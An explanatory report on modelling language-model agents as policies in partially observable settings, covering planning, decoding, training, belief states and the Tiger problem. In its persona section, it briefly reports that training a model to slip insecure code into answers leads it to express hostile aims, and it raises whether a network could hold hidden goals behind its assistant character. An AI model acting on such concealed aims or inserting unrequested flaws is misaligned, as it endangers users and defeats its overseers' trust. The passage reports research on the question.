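# Language models as policies in a world they cannot observe: what the model assumes, why its actions are only probable, and which guarantees are lost

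## Planners, policies and language models: the background

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal by acting, receiving some information about the result, and acting again. In many recent agents, a large language model chooses the actions. Such a model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. An ordinary program around it, called the scaffold, builds its prompts, reads its output and runs any tools the output calls for. Machines that choose actions are much older than language models, and most of the terms for describing the new agents come from two older fields, automated planning and reinforcement learning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces automated planning to the wish, around 1966, to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Planning uses a written model of what every action does. Reinforcement learning,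 which can work without such a model, uses trial and reward to improve a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

### An old backup and a full disk

Suppose an agent manages a server whose disk is nearly full. It can free space by deleting an old backup, which is harmless as long as a newer backup is sound. The newer backup is sound with probability 0.9, but the agent cannot see whether it is. The agent can delete the old backup, stop and leave the disk as it is, or run a check that always correctly reports whether the newer backup is sound. Deleting or stopping ends the task, but after a check the agent still has to choose what to do.

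| Action | If the new backup is sound | If the new backup is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backup | +10 | −100 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Run the check | −1, then choose again | −1, then choose again |

The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. Here it is whether the old backup still exists and whether the new one is sound. The soundness of the new backup is the *hidden state*, the part the agent cannot see when it acts. An *action* is any move open to the agent, and the *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after an action in a given state. In this example, deleting always removes the old backup and checking leaves the disk unchanged, so the agent is uncertain only about the state, not about the effects of its actions. In other problems the effects are also random, so Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*,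 writes the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a noise term.

An *observation* is the information the agent receives from the world, and it may be partial or faulty. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what lies ahead, so the same view of a door fits many different places, each of which may require a different move. Similarly, a message that the disk is 97% full does not show whether the new backup is sound or damaged. The agent therefore has to rely on its *history*, the record of its past actions and observations. The standard formal model of acting under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which developers train and test agents, defines an environment as a POMDP.

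An agent's aim can be stated as a goal or as a reward. A *goal* is a condition on the state that either holds or does not. A *reward* is a number attached to taking an action in a state, and the agent usually aims for the largest expected sum of rewards. Designers can turn a goal into a reward by setting the reward to 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise, but a goal carries less information than a table of rewards. "The disk has free space" is true after the deletion whatever the condition of the new backup, and only the reward of −100 shows that one of these outcomes is a disaster. In long tasks, designers often make late rewards count for less. Murphy calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

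### How a planner finds its actions

A classical planner searches an explicit model of actions for a sequence that reaches a goal. For each action, the model lists preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. The format goes back to STRIPS, a 1971 planner that the Stanford Research Institute used for a robot named Shakey, and the standard language today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a toy world of blocks. The action PutDownBlock has one precondition, that the robot is holding the block. Its effects are that the robot no longer holds the block, the robot's hand is empty, the block is on the table, and the block is clear. PDDL puts rules like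 this one in a domain description and the objects, initial state and goal in a separate problem description, so the same rules can be used for any number of problems (*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, 2025).

Aiello and Georgievski give a small example in which a person is at home, without keys, behind a locked door, and the goal is to be outside with the keys. Three yes-or-no facts describe each state, so there are eight possible states. A *forward search* begins in the initial state and lists the actions whose preconditions hold. At first, the only one is getting the keys. The search computes the resulting state and lists the actions possible there, which include opening the door and dropping the keys. If it tries opening the door first, leaving becomes possible, the state after leaving satisfies the goal, and the search returns "get keys, open door, leave".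 If it tries dropping the keys first, it has to go back and try opening the door instead.

The result is a *valid plan*, which means that, according to the model, every action is permitted when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. Forward search is sound (every plan it returns is valid) and complete (it finds a plan if one exists).

Planning is difficult because the problems can be very large. For a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the action "load" alone has 45 million versions. Even deciding whether a plan exists is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, rules that guide the search toward the goal faster, which they derive automatically from the problem description. *UniDomain* (2025), a paper on robot planning, names Fast Downward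 as one such off-the-shelf planner.

Classical planning also assumes that the initial state is completely known, that each action has exactly one outcome in each state, and that nothing changes except through the actions in the model. The backup case violates the first assumption. A programmer could make "the new backup is sound" a precondition of deleting, but the problem description would then have to state whether the backup is sound, and nobody has that information. Other planning methods relax these assumptions and allow for unknown states or uncertain effects, but someone or something must still supply the model.

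### What a language model computes

Nobody gives a language model a list of preconditions and effects. It receives text. The text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands, and for every token in the vocabulary the network computes a score for how well it would continue the text so far. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

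probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The model outputs only that list of probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common description of a language model as predicting the next best word, because the model does not output a best word. Choosing a word is a separate decision, which can be made in several ways.

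Aboulalaâ pictures the probabilities for the next token as a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. *Sampling* picks a random point on the line and outputs the token whose piece contains it. Even if a token with probability 0.45 has the longest piece, sampling picks a different token 55% of the time. *Greedy decoding* always picks the token with the longest piece. With either method, the new token is added to the text and the network computes new probabilities for the next position.

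Two adjustments to the token probabilities are common. *Temperature* divides every score by a number T before the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, they become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *Truncation* sets the lowest probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Without it, every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context. If the absurd tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 sampled tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the model will generate everything after it based on text that includes the mistake.

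Greedy decoding avoids that risk but may not find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the most probable text starting with B has probability 0.36.

The language model generates a command to delete a file as a string of tokens like any other. The command becomes an action when the scaffold recognises it in the output and runs it. The command's probability is how likely the model is to continue the text with it, whereas the 0.9 in the backup case is a probability about the backup itself.

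### How training sets the probabilities

In *pre-training*, developers run the network over a huge collection of existing text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to each actual next token. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in this measure refers to the world. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text. This is often a good sign that the continuation is true or sensible, but only because people often write true and sensible things. Murphy classes pre-training as behaviour cloning, which means learning a policy by imitation.

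Further training then shifts the probabilities. Developers may first continue the imitation on a smaller set of example answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model produces its own answers and a reward determines which of them become more likely. In one version, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on the code.

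It is easiest to see how rewards change a model's probabilities in a method called GRPO, which Li and colleagues describe. The model answers the same question several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass the test and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the successes more probable and those of the failures less probable. A penalty limits how far the new probabilities move from those the model had before this training.

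The same procedure extends to agents that act over many turns. The important difference, Murphy notes, is that the effects of an action on an outside system are typically unknown, and some are irreversible. The reward may also arrive only at the end, after dozens of actions. Unlike pre-training alone, reinforcement learning makes the model's probabilities reflect the consequences of actions, but only those that occurred in the training environments and that the reward measured. How much it adds is in dispute. Murphy reads the research as showing that the reasoning habits that seemed to emerge during such training were mostly present in the pre-trained model already, and that the training amplified them.

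### From household plans to agents

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of taking actions straight from a pre-trained model. It used VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open". The prompt held one example task with its steps, then the name of a new task, and the model wrote the steps for the new task. The model received no further training, no description of the rooms and no information about how earlier steps had turned out.

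Huang and colleagues scored the plans for 88 tasks in two ways. Ten people judged whether the steps would accomplish the task, and a simulator tested whether the plan could be executed. An executable plan had to use permitted actions and recognisable objects, and meet each action's preconditions (an agent cannot take milk from a closed fridge). For the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the judges rated 78% of the plans correct, but the simulator could execute 8%. The judges rated 70% of human-written plans correct, though the people who wrote them had to use the simulator's restricted vocabulary.

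To close the gap, Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 steps the simulator allowed and replaced each step the model wrote with the allowed step closest in meaning, before the model wrote the next one. They also chose an example more similar to the task for each prompt. Executability rose to 73% for GPT-3 and 79% for Codex, a related model for writing code. Correctness fell to 66% for GPT-3 and 55% for Codex, partly because a compound instruction such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" matches no single allowed step.

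Since none of these aids told the model anything about the particular house, the 8% cannot be attributed solely to the model's inability to see it. Much of the trouble was wording. For example, the simulator could not parse "Microwave the chocolate milk", although the instruction is sensible. But better wording does not help when the right steps depend on what is in the room, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not handle a task like stacking two plates to the right of a cup for this reason.

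Murphy describes several later systems that used information from their environment. SayCan, a system for robots, weighted the language model's score for each available skill by a separately learned estimate of that skill's value in the current situation. ReAct prompted a model to write out its reasoning before it acted, and Reflexion added feedback on earlier actions. Both relied on the prompt alone and left the model's parameters unchanged, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tool use.

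In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

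## What it means to call a language model a policy

A policy assigns probabilities to actions, but a language model assigns them to tokens. To use the model as a policy, a scaffold has to turn the history into text and then turn the model's text into an action. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) includes both conversions in its definition.

### From a history to an action

A *serialiser* is a fixed rule that writes the history out as a prompt. A simple one writes the instructions and then every action and observation so far, in order. Given that prompt and a decoding rule (a temperature and perhaps truncation), the model assigns a probability to every possible output string. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 12-token command whose tokens each have probability 0.95 has probability 0.54. A *parser* then extracts an action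 from the string, or returns a failure symbol if it finds none.

Many strings can parse to the same action, so the policy adds them up:

π(a | h) = the sum of q(y | φ(h)) over all strings y for which ψ(y) = a

Here h is the history, φ the serialiser, q the model's distribution over output strings, ψ the parser and a the action.

Suppose the agent has just received the message that the disk is 97% full. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the model can produce only six strings.

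| Output string | Probability | Action after parsing |
|---|---|---|
| `verify new_backup.tar` | 0.35 | Run the check |
| `rm old_backup.tar` | 0.25 | Delete |
| `rm -f old_backup.tar` | 0.15 | Delete |
| `rm ./old_backup.tar` | 0.10 | Delete |
| `exit` | 0.05 | Stop |
| "The disk is nearly full, so perhaps" | 0.10 | Failure |

The policy deletes the old backup with probability 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.50. Deletion is the most probable action even though the check is the most probable string, because the probability of deletion is split across three wordings.

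The way the scaffold handles failures also changes the policy, even though the model stays the same. If the scaffold reruns the model on the same prompt until it gets a readable action, the probability of deleting rises to 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.56. If it treats a failure as a decision to stop, the probability of stopping rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

Because an action's probability is summed over all the wordings that produce it, a model can vary its wording without varying its actions. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that operates a phone: at a higher temperature, it may simply tap different points on the same button. A small change in wording can also produce a different action. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out that "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box"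 differ by one word but have different results.

Gurjar and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, choose 500 times among options that each gave a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. The model picked the best option 10% of the time at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7. At temperature 1.5 it did so 68% of the time, but it also produced more invalid actions. This fits the point about wording, although moderate temperatures would also have little effect on a model that put nearly all its probability on one option.

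In a simpler, memoryless form of the definition, the serialiser writes out only the current state, so the policy is π(a | s) instead of π(a | h). This loses nothing in noughts and crosses, where the board shows everything that matters for the next move. Szot and colleagues use a similar form, with the goal and the latest observation in the prompt, which is equivalent only if the observation reveals the state. It does not on the server. If the agent ran the check and then listed the files before deciding, the latest observation would be the list of files, and the prompt would no longer contain the result of the check. Chattopadhayay and Halder propose including a belief state in the prompt, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state given the history.

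### The policy and the things around it

One language model can serve as a policy, a world model or a planner, so the three are easy to confuse. The model is part of a policy when it is asked for the next command, and a world model when it is asked what would happen if the agent deleted the old backup. A world model predicts the result of an action but does not choose which action to take. A planner searches such predictions for a complete plan, whereas a policy only has to supply the next action and need not make any explicit prediction. In the household experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model wrote entire plans without searching. It acted as a policy whose history contained no observations.

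Authors disagree about where the policy ends and the rest of the agent begins. Li and colleagues identify the policy with the model's parameters. This works during training, when the serialiser and parser usually stay the same and only the parameters change, but it fails as a general definition because the same parameters can give different action probabilities under different prompts. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions by using the same model with two prompts, one for writing a search query and one for writing an answer from the passages found.

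Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, therefore assign the policy to the model and the scaffold jointly:

π_overall(a | s) = f(π_LLM(a | s), π_scaffold(a | s))

The model determines the choice of tokens, while the scaffold handles the prompting strategy, tool-call routing and memory management. Ríos-García and colleagues use s for the task prompt plus the record of the conversation. In this report's terms, s is a history and does not include the hidden state. They leave the function f general. In the simplest case, f is given by the three-step definition, with the scaffold supplying the serialiser and the parser. Chattopadhayay and Halder treat chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning first), reflection and scratchpads as variations on the serialiser and parser. These techniques all change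 the probabilities, but the result is still a map from histories to actions.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convenience. Ríos-García and colleagues place the tools in the environment, but Luo and colleagues count them as part of the agent, which they define broadly as any software that calls a language model while running. In the server example, both conventions give the same probability of deleting the backup.

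The effect of changing a scaffold depends on how much of it is changed. Ríos-García and colleagues ran three models with two scaffolds more than 25,000 times, on tasks in eight scientific domains, and estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate test questions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. But the two scaffolds differed mainly in whether the model wrote its tool calls in running text or in a structured format, and the surrounding loop was the same. The 1.5% therefore measures the effect of swapping one ordinary scaffold for another, not how much scaffolds contribute overall. In Huang and colleagues' household experiment, by contrast, step-matching and better-chosen examples amounted to a new parser and serialiser, and they made most of GPT-3's plans executable.

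### What counts as one action

So far we have treated an action as something like a tool call. We can also define it as a single token or a whole reply, and the definition we choose changes what the policy is.

If each token is an action, the policy is the model's next-token distribution after the decoding rule is applied, and no parser is needed. For most tokens, the transition function is also known exactly, because the next text is the old text plus one token. The outside world affects the text only when a token completes a command and the scaffold runs it. Reinforcement learning on single answers, as in mathematics, usually treats each token as an action.

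When actions are tool calls, the policy sums over wordings, as in the table, and over any reasoning the model writes before the call. Suppose half of the probability goes to reasoning that mentions the risk of a damaged backup. If the model deletes after 10% of such reasoning and after 90% of the rest, the policy deletes with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50. Ríos-García and colleagues instead count each reasoning step as an action, which lengthens the history but changes nothing outside it.

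Luo and colleagues treat the whole output of one model call as the action. Every string, even an unreadable one, is therefore an action, and `rm old_backup.tar` and `rm -f old_backup.tar` are different actions, although they have the same effect here. Their search agent performs two actions, the query and the answer, but the same run could easily contain several hundred if each token counted as an action. A success rate "per action" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts replies or tokens. Training has to connect the two levels as well. Luo and colleagues assign a run's final reward to every reply in the run, then use a method such as GRPO to pass it down to the tokens.

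### Five assumptions

The description is useful for predicting or trusting an agent only under some further conditions.

1. The prompt holds what matters from the history. Long histories may not fit into the text a model can take in at once, so scaffolds cut or summarise them.
2. The output can be read as an executable action. A malformed command, or a well-formed command that the environment does not permit, breaks this assumption.
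3. The distribution stays fixed between calls, so that the same prompt always has the same probabilities attached to it. Chattopadhayay and Halder warn that commercial services add randomness of their own, even at temperature zero.
4. Knowledge from text can stand in for the true transition function. Nobody has told the model what `rm` does on this particular server.
5. A likely continuation is a good action. Training makes this true only in part.

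Only the third assumption is needed for there to be a single policy; the other four affect whether that policy does anything useful. A rule that ignores half the history is still a policy, though probably a poor one, and a designer can list "failure" among the actions.

### One policy or many authors?

The main objection to calling a language model a policy is that a pre-trained model imitates many writers, so treating it as one decision-maker is misleading. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, A, others believe a different set, B, and a third group believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 ten-statement articles, each by a single writer, and trained a small network on them without identifying the writers.

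Of the articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial internal state to the average for A articles, the network generated A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to keep to one type of author within an article, but its articles taken together did not express a consistent view of the world they described. Andreas concludes that the network is clearly not an agent with intentions, even if it can be made to act like one.

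Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make the same case with the game of twenty questions. A model told to think of an object doesn't commit to one, as a person would, but only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues say that a model similarly holds a distribution over the characters it plays and narrows it as the conversation goes on. In their view, the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. They are writing about models before any fine-tuning.

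To apply the objection to the server, suppose the text so far is equally likely to come from a careful administrator, who deletes with probability 0.1, or a hasty one, who deletes with probability 0.9. The model then deletes with probability 0.5, which matches neither administrator. If it randomly samples a deletion, the text becomes nine times as likely to come from the hasty administrator as from the careful one, so the model continues as the hasty one with probability 0.9.

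The model still defines a policy, because a policy is just a rule that assigns action probabilities to each history, and the model does this once the parameters, serialiser, decoding rule and parser are fixed. A mixture of two administrators is also such a rule, even if its weights depend on the history. In twenty questions, the probability of each answer given the history is fixed in advance even though the object is not. If a designer wants the model to commit to an object, the scaffold can have it write the object into a hidden part of the history, a remedy Shanahan and colleagues also mention.

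*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) represents a language model's policy as a table. Its simulated agents each choose a name based on what is in their memory. The researchers computed the model's probabilities once for every possible memory, stored them, and ran the simulations from the resulting table without calling the model again. This is equivalent to sampling from the model each time. It works because there are few possible memories and the name always appears at the same place in the output. Such a table also exists in principle for an agent on a real server, but nobody could write it out.

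Later training has also narrowed the range of authors. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a shift from viewing a model as having countless passing characters to viewing it as having a default character, the helpful assistant, shaped by training and prompts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training mainly selects and refines this character from those the model learned to imitate in pre-training.

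Even so, the character depends on the serialiser's chat formatting. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, the model continued it as part of a data file for a programming notebook. Prompts can also evoke other characters. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier correctly identified which of 43 assigned personas had written a post or comment 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. One set of parameters still contains many policies, and the prompt has a large influence on which one the model follows.

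### What the reply leaves unexplained

The reply is correct, but it holds for any fixed mapping, including a table of random numbers, so it gives no reason to expect any particular behavior on an untested history. The persona account does give such reasons, and it can explain two results that the definition of a policy would not lead anyone to predict. Training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can make it express hostile aims in unrelated conversations, and the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by what the training examples imply about the character: a programmer who plants flaws unasked is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is following instructions.

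Marks and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's goals belong entirely to the character, or whether some other part of the network has its own goals and selects or plays the character to pursue them. Two networks, one of each kind, could give the same action probabilities for every history in a test set and different probabilities for a history outside it.

A model that predicts experts perfectly may still act worse than they do when it is used as a policy. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why with an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records that omit what the expert knew. The model correctly gives each box a one-half chance of being opened, and it also learns that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. When the model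 itself picks a box at random, it then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if an expert had made it. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the hidden facts that came before them, and to learn only from the actions' effects.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a related fault that occurs even when no facts are hidden from the model. A player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Suppose we train a model on players who choose at random, then have it imitate the winners. Random players win a quarter of the time when they start with diamonds and half the time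 when they start with hearts, so two thirds of the winners started with hearts. The model therefore starts with hearts with probability 2/3. If it started with diamonds, it would always choose the other two diamonds, but its first move reflects how often random players failed to do so. Its chance of winning is 2/3, which is better than the random players' 3/8 but worse than the certain win from always choosing diamonds.

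The model already predicts these players perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not help. Retraining it on its own games, and again imitating the winners, does help. Each round doubles the odds of starting with diamonds, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite tasks with a win-or-lose reward at the end, such retraining converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that the model observes the state and that an environment reports which games it won.

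## What is unobserved, and what the text of the history leaves out

The proof by Douglas and colleagues assumes that the model observes the state. An agent on a real server usually does not, and it may be missing other things too.

In the backup example, the agent does not know whether the new backup is sound. It is missing information about the current state, which it gets by running the check.

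The agent may also not know the transition function. An administrator might have replaced the `rm` command with one that moves files to a trash folder on the same disk, in which case deleting the old backup would free no space. The check wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only the new backup. The agent would have to read the server's configuration or try the command on a file that nobody needs.

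Finally, the goal may be only partly stated. An instruction to free some disk space leaves out the possible loss of 100 and whether the law requires the owner to keep the old one. An agent that knew every file and every command would still have to ask.

One can treat all three gaps as hidden state. *Belief Memory* (2026), a paper on how agents store what they learn, does this with a user's preferences. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe the same step for an uncertain transition function, whose unknown parameters become part of the state and are learned from the effects of the agent's actions. But this requires a list of the possible preferences or transition functions, with a starting probability for each, and language-model agents rarely come with such a list. As *PABU* (2026) points out, in practice neither the environment's dynamics nor the best way to condense a history is known, so the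 standard approach is to put the whole history into the prompt.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Besides states, actions, a transition function and rewards, a POMDP has an *observation function*, which gives the probability of each observation given the last action and the state it led to. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) splits an agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief state (the probabilities of the possible hidden states), and a policy, which chooses actions from the belief state alone.

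After an action a and an observation o, the estimator computes the new probability of each state s′ with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × [the sum of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) over all states s] ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, starting from the old belief b. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the observation was in that state, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

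Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it does so with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, and if it runs into the end of the row it stays where it is. Suppose the agent tries to move east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The observation rules out the third square, and rescaling the others gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the probability of the easternmost square is 0.74, so the agent has a good idea of where it is even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

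The belief is enough for choosing the best action because the future depends on the past only through the current state. If two histories lead to the same belief, every future observation and reward has the same probability after both, whatever the agent does next, so the same action is best. The estimator can also discard the old history, since it computes each belief from the one before. All this assumes what Kaelbling and colleagues call a complete and correct model of the world's dynamics.

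### Two doors and a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the theory with the Tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen. Each time it does, it loses 1 point and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

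If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the belief rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening that door is worth about +6.7, before subtracting 2 for having listened twice. A reading on the left and a reading on the right cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more readings one side has than the other.

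| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

An agent that acted only on the most probable state would open a door after one reading and lose 6.5 on average, so an agent needs the probabilities as well. When only one decision is left, opening is better than listening if the belief is above 0.90. If the game restarts after every opening, the best long-run rule is to listen until one side leads by two readings, which takes 2.7 readings on average. With a sensor that is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five.

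An agent can follow such a rule with only a counter. Kaelbling and colleagues show that for many problems a small diagram of this kind can replace the belief state entirely, so the agent can act optimally without computing any probabilities while it runs.

### The argument against acting on raw text

A language model receives the readings as text. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that this explains several familiar failures of agents, such as committing to an answer while the evidence is still ambiguous.

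1. The best action depends on the history only through the belief.
2. Histories with the same belief can have different texts. "Left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both put the tiger on the left with probability 0.97.
3. A language model's output probabilities depend on the text, so in general they differ between the two histories.
4. A language model can therefore act differently in two situations that call for the same action.
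5. An ordinary scaffold does not compute the belief, so the model has to recover it from the text at every step, and it does this unreliably.

They conclude that a separate program should compute the belief, and that the model should see the belief instead of the history.

The first four steps are convincing but prove little by themselves. A model that listens with probability 0.02 after one history and 0.03 after the other already acts differently by the argument's definition, but the difference may barely affect its performance. The practical case depends on the fifth step, a claim about how well models actually calculate.

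A policy that sees the full history can do anything that a policy that sees only the belief can do, because the belief is computed from the history. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept this objection as mathematically correct, but reply that a language model sees only a written version of the history, which can omit things, depends on the order of events and changes with the formatting.

The reply conflates omissions with irrelevant detail. Omissions are more serious, because no reasoning can recover early readings that the scaffold has cut from the prompt, whereas a good enough reader can ignore irrelevant detail. The readings in a Tiger game fit on a few lines, and a model that compared the number of lefts and rights would follow the optimal rule. A model that knows the sensor's reliability can also write out the Bayes' rule calculation before it acts, so Chattopadhayay and Halder go too far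 when they write that no amount of reasoning over raw text recovers what Bayes' rule provides.

The objection also has a gap, because a reader cannot tell from the readings alone how reliable the sensor is. Two readings on the left justify a belief of 0.97 if the sensor is right 85% of the time, but only 0.78 if it is right 65% of the time. In the second case, opening the right-hand door is worth −14.7. The belief depends on the history together with the starting probabilities, the transition function and the observation function. A reader who lacks these cannot work out the belief even from a complete transcript. Whether a language model has learned them from its training is a separate question.

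### The Tiger test

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their proposal on the Tiger problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each game ended when the model opened a door. They compared three versions of the agent, each instructed to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. The first received only the latest reading. The second also kept a description of its belief in its own words. The third received no readings, only the exact probabilities from a program that applied Bayes' rule.

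With the exact belief, the model opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games, after listening 1.45 times on average. The other two versions each succeeded in 32 of 40 games and always opened a door on the first turn, relying on a single reading. The average discounted score was 3.1 with the exact belief and −12.0 without it, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (−4.4 to 8.2 and −25.8 to 1.8).

In a separate run, the same set-up with the exact belief succeeded in only 21 of 25 games (84%). These games reused random seeds from the main run, which fixed the tiger's position and the sensor's errors, so the model must have lost at least two games it had won before. Chattopadhayay and Halder attribute the difference to variation in GPT-4o's output between calls. The model still responded to the belief it received. When they switched off the part of the program that learns from readings, the belief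 stayed at 0.5 and the model was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

A more serious problem is that the published prompts for the two weaker versions omit the sensor's 85% accuracy, which the exact probabilities already take into account. The test therefore cannot separate the benefit of an explicit belief from the benefit of knowing how accurate the sensor is.

It also does not test the argument about histories. The two weaker versions opened a door immediately, so they never accumulated a history that could mislead them. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to include an agent that sees the full record of the game, and a version that adds recent raw history to the exact belief, but they did not have the budget for either. They also left out two classical planners and an agent that reasons step by step. They had planned to compare the model's actions after different histories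 with the same belief, but found no usable pairs in the Tiger games. The result is suggestive, but it comes from a small test of an old model.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Suppose a program updates the belief by Bayes' rule, using the environment's true transition and observation functions. Suppose also that the language model's choice depends on the history only through that belief, so that any two histories leading to the same belief give the same action probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the next belief and action then depend only on the current belief and action. The agent's expected reward equals what the model's policy would earn in a fully observable problem whose states are the beliefs.

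The paper calls this soundness, which is weaker than optimality. The abstract says that the agent inherits the optimality guarantees of classical theory, but the paper later makes clear that the theorem does not assert that the language model chooses well, so even a model that opened a door at random would satisfy it.

The theorem also needs a known and correct model of the environment. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of the guarantees hold if the model is wrong. If a program has learned the model from data, the theorem holds for the learned model, and applies to the real environment only as far as that model is accurate. For the server, somebody would have to supply the probability that a new backup is damaged, the error rate of the check, and the effects of each command.

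The number of possible states is another obstacle. If each of 40 files may be sound or damaged, there are about 1.1 trillion states, and storing a separate probability for each one soon becomes impractical. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest approximations, such as representing the belief by a weighted sample of states, but the theorem's equality then holds only approximately.

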